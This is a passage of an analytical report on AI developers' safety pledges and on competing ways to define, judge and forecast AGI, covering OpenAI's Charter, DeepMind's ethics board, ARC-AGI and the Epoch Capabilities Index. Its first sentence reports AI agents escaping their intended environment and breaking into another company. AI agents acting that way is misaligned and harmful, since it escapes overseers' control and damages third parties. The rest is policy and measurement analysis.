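OpenAI has shown it can stop work for other reasons. In August 2026 some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, as Curi and colleagues report. That pause followed a specific incident that harmed another company, but no comparable event marks the moment when a rival's chances pass 50 percent.

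### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They omit OpenAI's earlier promise to step aside for a safer project, as Euronews (2026) reported.

The closest equivalent to the old Charter clause is a sentence under "resilience". Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety or societal problems. This is a prediction, whereas the Charter used the words "we commit", and it drops the promise to stop competing. However, the new sentence is broader in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, which the old clause, on its more likely reading, could not.

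OpenAI may have had a principled reason for the change. If the leading projects merge, one organisation ends up with AGI and no serious competitor. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and concluded that the technology should be shared so widely that nobody has the ring. The April principles also prefer decentralised power to a handful of companies controlling superintelligence. That view is a reason to dislike stop-and-assist, but Altman did not give it as his reason for leaving the clause out. The April document never mentions the clause, which is hard to reconcile with his promise in the same text to be transparent about such changes.

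The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, including its assurance that it would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. That same month, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by stating that the five new principles guide its work. It is unclear from either document whether the Charter or the principles take precedence. OpenAI has also changed its mission statement six times in nine years, dropping the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit company (Gioino, 2026).

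OpenAI's statements have increasingly favoured restraint that binds everyone at once. The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit suits gradual progress because it applies every year, without anyone having to announce that AGI is near. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

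There is a good case for collective restraint. If one company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place, and Curi and colleagues find that AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down on their own. The stop-and-assist clause partly addressed that worry, since OpenAI would have helped the careful project instead of just leaving the race. But collective restraint requires others to agree, and the American government has so far been unwilling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country cannot pause because China won't. A company that calls for shared limits gives up nothing until someone imposes them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

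### DeepMind's ethics board

Before Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to decide who would control AGI. The best public account is a report in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, relayed by 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. A person familiar with the deal told the magazine that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. The agreement reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created and prevented Google from taking DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

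If that account is accurate, the agreement was stronger than OpenAI's Charter because it bound another company and put a specific body in charge. But Google then bought the other party, which weakened the agreement because a subsidiary can enforce a contract against its owner only through managers whom the owner can replace. Outsiders do not know how the agreement defined AGI or whether anyone besides the two companies had a right to enforce it.

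DeepMind's managers evidently wanted more independence than this arrangement gave them, because they kept negotiating. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, among other options. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear from the reports whether this board replaced the 2014 one. Either way, a right to review is much weaker than sole control, and most of the reviewers would work for Google, which the 2014 board was supposed to keep at a distance.

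As far as is publicly known, DeepMind's later arrangements are internal. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist. In August 2026 co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since the start, moved from chief executive to chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily control and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several engineers told Nolan that they feared for the old firewall between DeepMind and Google. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that his main concern was the roadmap for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, "as we progress toward AGI".

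That remark points to a problem the ethics board would have faced even with its powers intact. The reported agreement seems to be written for AGI as a distinct invention, which DeepMind can hand to the board when it is ready. If AGI comes from a series of improvements to Gemini, Google will already be selling the previous version, and its engineers will know most of how the next one works. A board that waited for AGI to take control would have to remove a model from products that depend on it.

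### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would allow development only once there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep the system under control. The prohibition would apply before superintelligence exists, whereas most pledges of this kind take effect once the technology arrives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, organised the statement and gives this wording in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

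When a condition is so vague that experts can't agree whether it has been met, the existing rules stay in place. This favours the developer if the condition starts a duty, and favours caution if it lifts a ban. Suppose ten experts decide by majority vote and split five to five. A tie on whether a rival is close to AGI would let OpenAI carry on as before, while a tie on whether superintelligence is safe to build would leave the ban in place.

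While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI had some reason to avoid publishing a clear measure of AGI. Under a ban on superintelligence, the companies that want to build it need evidence that it is safe, so they have a reason to pay for safety research and to agree on tests that outsiders will believe.

The corresponding danger is that a ban never ends, even if ending it would be safe. Scientists may be unable to reach a consensus about controlling something that no one has built. OpenAI reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and Altman and Pachocki expect to need AI systems as research partners to make enough progress on alignment. If they are right, a ban that started at too low a capability level would block the work needed to lift it. The signatories can answer that they object only to superintelligence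 and welcome AI tools short of it.

But this answer requires a boundary between the two, and gradual progress blurs it. A developer can describe each new model as a slightly better tool, and may be right each time. Uneven skills give the developer another excuse, because a system that surpasses every mathematician but cannot manage a long project does not outperform people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The statement's vagueness therefore helps developers while people are still arguing about whether a ban applies, even though it favours caution once the ban does apply. A workable law would need a more measurable test for when the ban starts to apply.

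Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Pollsters could repeat the question each year, but the statement doesn't define how much support would count as strong buy-in. The signatories promised nothing about their own conduct, so a government would still have to enact the ban. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

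### What an unenforceable promise is worth

Pledges of this kind can still do some good. A written purpose gives employees something to appeal to when a manager proposes a shortcut, helps applicants decide whether they want to work at the company, and gives critics a standard to hold it to. Because OpenAI had put a promise in writing, Euronews could report that the company had dropped it, just as critics of Anthropic could object when it abandoned its commitment to pause. Vague wording also has some merit, since OpenAI could not have foreseen in 2018 which companies would matter eight years later, and a precise trigger might have named the wrong benchmark.

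A promise with an undefined trigger can lapse without anyone breaking it. In 2023 OpenAI advertised two safeguards, a cap on investors' returns and a stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI had to reorganise the company, negotiate with Microsoft and announce the result to remove the cap, so everyone knows roughly when it ended. It could escape the stop-and-assist clause by doing nothing. If the clause should have taken effect at some point between 2024 and 2026, no one can name the day, and OpenAI can sincerely say that the day never came.

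OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort. Twice a year, it could ask a panel of outside forecasters for each leading developer's chance of building AGI within two years, and publish the answers. Whenever a rival's chance passed 50 percent, OpenAI would explain whether it considered that rival value-aligned and safety-conscious, and what it intended to do. It could still decide to keep competing, but it would have to explain that decision publicly.

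## Deciding whether AGI has arrived when skills are uneven

A panel that estimates each developer's chance of building AGI has to know what would count as AGI, but people who accept the same definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Around the end of 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met at least the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not meet that definition because it still could not do some useful cognitive jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

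Uneven capability makes disputes about whether AGI has arrived likely. Helen Toner, a former member of the OpenAI board that was to decide when AGI had arrived, points out that if AI had advanced like a pupil going from preschool to a doctorate, one system might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because AI's skills are so uneven, she expects long gaps between when one definition is met and when another is. She lists serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI already existed, while other people still put it a decade or more away.

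*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) attributes the unevenness to training data. Models learn from records of human behaviour. Some brain functions shape that behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so models are unreliable at tasks that depend on those functions.

Performance is also uneven within a single skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then confidently answer a similar-looking one wrong. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. This is a problem for any judge who relies on a sample of tasks. If Alder's system passes 410 of 500 office tasks, Birch can fairly ask how it would do on 500 very similar ones.

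### Five skills and three dates

Suppose an AI system is scored on five skills, with 100 as human level for each, and gets 140, 120, 95, 60 and 20. Each score rises by 20 points a year. If AGI means human level at most skills, it arrives in 0.25 years, when the third score reaches 100. If it means an average score of 100, it arrives in 0.65 years, because the average is now 87. If it means human level at every skill, it arrives in four years, when the lowest score reaches 100. A licence that lasts "until AGI" would run 16 times as long under the strictest of these definitions as under the loosest.

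In practice, skills grow at different rates. Every row of the table below has the same total growth, 100 points a year, but a different split among the skills.

| Points gained per year, strongest skill to weakest | Most skills (years) | Average (years) | Every skill (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 |
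| 40, 40, 2, 9, 9 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 8.9 |

The gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 3.75 years to about 2.4 if the weak skills catch up, and grows to 7.75 years if the strong skills pull ahead. If the weakest skill stopped improving, the "every skill" standard would never be met.

Even the order changes in the last row, where the average reaches 100 while three of the five skills are still below human level, because the two strongest offset the other three. A developer that wanted an early declaration under an average rule could put all its effort into what its system already did best. The average also depends on the scale. Rescoring the strongest skill as 200 instead of 140 would raise today's average to 99 without changing when any skill reaches human level.

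One remedy is to cap each skill's score at 100 before averaging. The present average then falls to 75. A capped average can reach 100 only when every skill scores 100, so using it with a pass mark of 100 is the same as using an "every skill" rule.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's scheme is close to the "most skills" rule. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by depth (how well they do a task compared with people) and breadth (whether they do a narrow set of tasks or a wide range). An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Virtuoso", later renamed "Exceptional", the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To earn a level as a general system, an AI has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles count only people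 who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so they rated these systems "Emerging AGI". Their grid also lists the leading language models as "Competent Narrow AI" for the tasks they did well. A September 2025 revision kept these ratings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow rating and concludes that the scheme denies the models any level of genuine AGI.

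The grid also shows how much familiar definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" matches most earlier uses of the term, but that OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour fits "Exceptional AGI" better. If a contract used the Charter's definition, its AGI clause might not apply until a system was two levels above the one most people had in mind.

Applying the phrase "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of tasks, which the paper leaves to a future benchmark. The paper also recognises only two degrees of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two, and they grade generality by degrees in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Under a scale like theirs, a system that mastered 45 percent of tasks and one that mastered 5 percent would no longer both count simply as narrow.

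*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and other DeepMind researchers (March 2026), is a step towards the missing benchmark. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same unpublished tasks, and a third party would audit the results. Each system would get ten percentiles, one for each faculty, instead of a single score.

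The 2026 standard is stricter than the 2023 rule in one way and looser in another. To match the generality of human intelligence, a system must now keep up with people in every faculty instead of most tasks. But it is compared with ordinary adults instead of skilled ones, so an AI that drafts contracts better than 80 percent of adults and worse than 80 percent of lawyers would be above the median in the 2026 sample and below it under the 2023 rule. Burnell and colleagues rated only hypothetical systems, and they consider existing tests too limited for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

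### Ten abilities and one percentage

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's results on different tests vary together. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

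| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, and the group does not appear to have published newer ones. They still show how unevenly AI capability grew. In two years the mathematics score rose from 4 to the maximum, while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero.

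Because no ability can add more than 10 percentage points to the total, requiring 100 percent is an "every skill" rule. Any lower pass mark brings back the problem with averages, because strong skills can hide a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also expect people to grade systems by hand, and accept that graders may reach different scores.

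Evaluators can also reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about whether to count a system's tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search and very long inputs as "contortions" that hide a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that a model looking up a historical date shows its ability to search rather than remember. An employer mostly cares whether the work gets done, which is a reason to count the tools. The best argument against counting them is that long inputs are a poor substitute for memory on a project that lasts weeks, which is the kind of work Alder's system failed at.

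The choice of average matters a great deal when one score is zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the same results with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and a lower p gives low scores more influence. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 58 (a point above the published total). As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 gets 16. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and GPT-5 gets 0. Fourati prefers to average the results over p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

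The score of 16 is very sensitive to zeros. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result. With a floor of 1 percent, the same scores would give about 39. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be just 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 54. All these averages give 100 to a system with full marks in everything, so choosing a different one changes the measured distance to AGI but not the definition of AGI.

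### Tests of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejects measuring intelligence by adding up skills. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns a new skill from little experience. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he argues that a developer can make a system skilled by training it on enough data, so a high score need not indicate any general ability to reason.

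In the original test, ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance stayed below 20 percent until 2024, when the winner of that year's competition reached 55.5 percent using limited computing power. In 2025, the winning entry on the harder ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 percent. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to explore and work out the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

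*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced this version of the benchmark, described it as the only test of its kind that AI had not saturated as of March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.6 percent on it. If a contract had used a 95 percent score on this benchmark as its trigger, its obligations would have come due within six months.

A defender of such a contract could say that Astra passed the test closest to Chollet's definition. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers design each version to be easy for people and hard for AI. They have replaced earlier versions as models caught up. On that approach, AGI arrives when nobody can devise another such test, so passing one version doesn't settle the matter. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can overfit even careful tests by training on similar puzzles. Models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin*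 (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid on it has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC challenge as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of their total score. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised GPT-5's score from 57 percent to 60. So a result that looks like AGI to someone who equates intelligence with learning efficiency would add only 3 points on a measure of the full range of human abilities.

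### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published by J. E. Aguilera Briones in June 2026, presents a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI. It grades each definition on five criteria: whether people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it specifies what AI is compared with (such as which humans), and whether results stay comparable over time. Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks.

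| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Verdict on the claim, from 2024–25 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without labour evidence |
| Place on a scale of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
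| Psychometric profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing (no threshold accepted) | Low | – | – | – | – | None |

Whether that claim holds depends largely on how one compares the machine with a "well-educated adult." Comparing them one task at a time can lead to a yes, but requiring the machine to have the adult's full range of abilities, as Hendrycks's group does, leads to a no from the same evidence.

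A separate audit of power over the definition records who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the definition. The audit produces no score because a company can write a good definition and still have a stake in the answer. DeepMind, for example, wrote a scheme that rates its own systems. The ARC programme is public and versioned, but its authors control the tasks.

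Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that no independent grader has checked whether they would give the same marks. The table is therefore best read as one informed person's judgement. Parts of it are also out of date. The "no" from learning tests relied on the 24 percent result of 2025, and anyone who still wanted to answer "no" after Astra would need a new reason.

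### Whether people can recognise AGI when it comes

DeepMind's Legg and Hassabis both treat AGI as a real target that people can test for, but they set different thresholds. Legg has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg co-authored, sets the threshold at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and predicts that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of them. In November, Legg put the probability of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent.

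Hassabis's bar for AGI is a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years. The date for Legg's lower bar is earlier, as one would expect when skills are uneven.

Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could recognise a success, and the system could not have memorised the answer if its makers kept later knowledge out of the training data. But the test is far too hard for a typical person, so failing it would not show that a system fell short of Legg's definition. A developer would also have to train a special model for the test, so the result would be evidence about a training method, and a contract would still need some way to connect that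 result to the product on sale.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. In AI Snake Oil they argue that AGI matters because of its supposed effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. A system's effects depend on the laws, products and working habits people build around it, and much of that is undecided at release. They imagine a stronger version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can use tools. This version would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program, and it would arguably meet several definitions of AGI. It would still be unable to learn from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real tasks.

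Altman moved some way towards this view. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a commitment that defines AGI by ability. Morris and colleagues rate potential instead of deployment because legal and social obstacles can delay the use of a capable system. Some commitments could also be applied after the fact. If arbitrators ruled in 2031 that AGI had arrived in 2028, Alder and Birch could settle three years of payments with a cheque. A late ruling would not work for a commitment to take safety precautions, because skipped precautions cannot be taken retroactively.

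Toner would mostly stop using the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful from a distance, when all existing AI was narrow, but became unhelpful once systems were inside it. She thinks anyone who expects AI to change everything at a certain point should name that point and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses; AI that can sustain itself without humans and so could dispense with them; and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

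Some milestones would make better triggers than others. A company could record how much of its research still depends on people, but scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Cotra has defined the self-sufficiency milestone in detail. AI would reach it when AI systems and their robots could keep power stations and chip factories running, and keep copying themselves, even if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. But she expects an ambiguous period first, when AI does most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still working are replaceable.

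Under Toner's approach, parties have to say what they are worried about before they choose a threshold. Their pledges can then take effect without a decision on whether AI has reached general intelligence. For example, a pledge meant to prevent a race between laboratories could depend on automated research, and one meant to protect workers could depend on employment.

### How forecasters word the question

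Published forecasts raise a small version of the contract problem, because someone later has to decide whether the event happened. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that this prediction has no definition. The *State of AI Report* also graded its ten predictions from the previous year, marking two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Its rule was that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" gives graders no conditions to check.

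The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts and experienced forecasters a much fuller definition. As Lee reports it, AI must outperform the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050, which is 23 years later than Benaich's, though the two dates may refer to different things.

The cost condition makes sense for anyone interested in jobs, but a system could meet it without becoming more capable. Suppose a system already does the work at 60 times the human cost. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the system's cost would drop below five times the human cost within a year, and the question would resolve as "AGI" only because the price fell.

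Forecasting sites often choose conditions that are easier to check. A Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" uses exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, as AI Snake Oil notes. A referee could resolve that question without ambiguity, but a yes would show only that a machine had done well in those exams. Metaculus also has questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such thresholds have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the conditions include robotics. They also find that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

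Few of these questions have been resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so there is little record of how referees handle a system that meets a question's wording but seems not to meet its intent. They also caution that better definitions would not end the argument, because colleagues with the same definition and data still reach very different conclusions.

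### Choosing a judge

The Microsoft–OpenAI agreements used first a board and then a panel, and Musk tried a court. A forecasting platform is a fourth possibility.

| Judge | Knowledge | Interest in the answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | Best; sees unreleased models | Large | Declares AGI when it suits the company |
| Expert panel | Good, if the company gives access | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Follows its members' own definitions |
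| Court | Relies on experts hired by each side | Usually none | Rules late, or never |
| Forecasting platform | Broad, but mostly public | Small, unless the parties take part | Applies the wording after the test has stopped being informative |

The people who know the most about AI tend not to be independent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Predicting progress differs from judging a finished system, but both require knowing what models can do, and the company leaders, who were the best informed, also had the most money at stake.

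Judges deciding whether AGI has arrived would rarely gain from the verdict, and they have long practice in interpreting disputed words. But they can act only when somebody with a right to sue brings a case. A leading AI benchmark can go from unsolved to nearly solved in six months, so the system in dispute may be obsolete before the court rules.

Expertise cannot settle how to define AGI when skills are uneven, even though an expert panel looks like the best compromise. Suppose a panel of three agrees on every score for the earlier five-skill system with equal growth. One member thinks AGI depends on most skills, another on the average and the third on every skill. A majority says AGI has arrived after 0.65 years. If the member who favours the average is replaced by a second who insists on every skill, the majority doesn't say so until four years have passed.

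Before the parties choose a panel to judge whether AGI has arrived, they should agree on which skills count, whom the system is compared with, whether tools are allowed, and whether the system needs most of the skills or all of them. The panel would then only have to measure the system against those rules. If one side still objected, a court could decide whether the panel had followed them, which requires much less knowledge of AI than deciding what intelligence is.

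## Whether measured capability rises smoothly or in jumps

Even if Alder and Birch agree on every rule for judging AGI, they will want to know whether they can predict when a model will reach the threshold. The firms can plan for the end of the licence a year ahead if leading models gain a few points with each release, but not if one model can gain in a day what used to take ten years.

A jump is progress well above what the earlier trend predicted. Fast growth alone doesn't count, because it can be predictable. If a quantity doubles every four months, anyone who knows the doubling time can forecast next year's value. One way to measure a jump is by how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same point. Suppose the licence ends when a score reaches 130, and the score is now 100 and rising by 10 points a year. A new model that scores 120 brings two years of progress at once and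 leaves the threshold one year away at the old rate.

The rate of improvement can also change without a jump in the score. If the score is still 100 but starts to rise by 30 points a year, the threshold is again a year away, but the firms can see the faster rise as it happens and change their plans.

### The same growth on different scales

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists METR's estimates as 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That five-day step accounts for 44 percent of the minutes gained since GPT-2 in 2019, but only 0.8 of the about 13 doublings over the same period.

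The horizon's growth can correctly be counted in minutes or in doublings. Doublings are better for spotting a change in the trend, because the horizon has grown exponentially from the start. But if a contract paid a developer for each minute of horizon, the payment would jump.

Percentage scores also distort growth. They cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a model that improves steadily seems to stall at first, then improve quickly, then stall again near the top. To follow progress for more than a few years, researchers have to combine many tests into one scale.

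### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models using many tests, nearly 40 when Epoch AI launched it. It can rank two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. Suppose model A gets 70 percent on an easy test and model C gets 60 percent on a hard one. Model B gets 90 percent on the easy test and 30 percent on the hard one. B beats A on the easy test and C beats B on the hard one, so C is probably the strongest, even though A has a higher percentage than C.

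The formula comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Two of the tests, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

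| Model's index score | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The best models have recently gained about 14 index points a year. At that pace, going from 20 to 80 percent takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The same progress would therefore look like a jump to someone who followed only ARC-AGI, but like a slow, steady rise to someone who followed only WeirdML.

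Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from all the available scores. The estimation uses no information about release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force the index to rise over time. Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In November 2026 Epoch AI began using a Bayesian method to calculate the ECI (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The method starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities for each model and narrows it as scores come in. Epoch publishes the average of the resulting distribution, with a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a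 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A contract could require, for instance, a 95 percent probability that a system has passed a stated level.

The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but its new statistical method can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent. Epoch AI enters 99.9 instead, and Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. This is plausible because, under the formula, an expected score of 99.9 percent on a test with ARC-AGI's slope puts a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99 percent puts it only 22 points above. The problem is worst for the strongest models, because they have the most scores of 100 percent.

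Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the formula, and a slightly different curve would space the models differently and could turn a straight trend into a gently bent one. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for particular tests, which would inflate some scores, and that a specialised model may score low even if it excels at its speciality.

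### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI has looked for a change in the index's trend at least three times. The earliest study covered models up to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, and the leading score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. When the researchers randomly resampled the data many times, the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so they were fairly sure that progress had accelerated but much less sure by how much.

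In April 2026, Epoch AI's broader study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight growth curves, from a single straight line to a "singularity" curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data from four measures and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. The measures were the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML. On the first three, two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through a problem before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a clean break.

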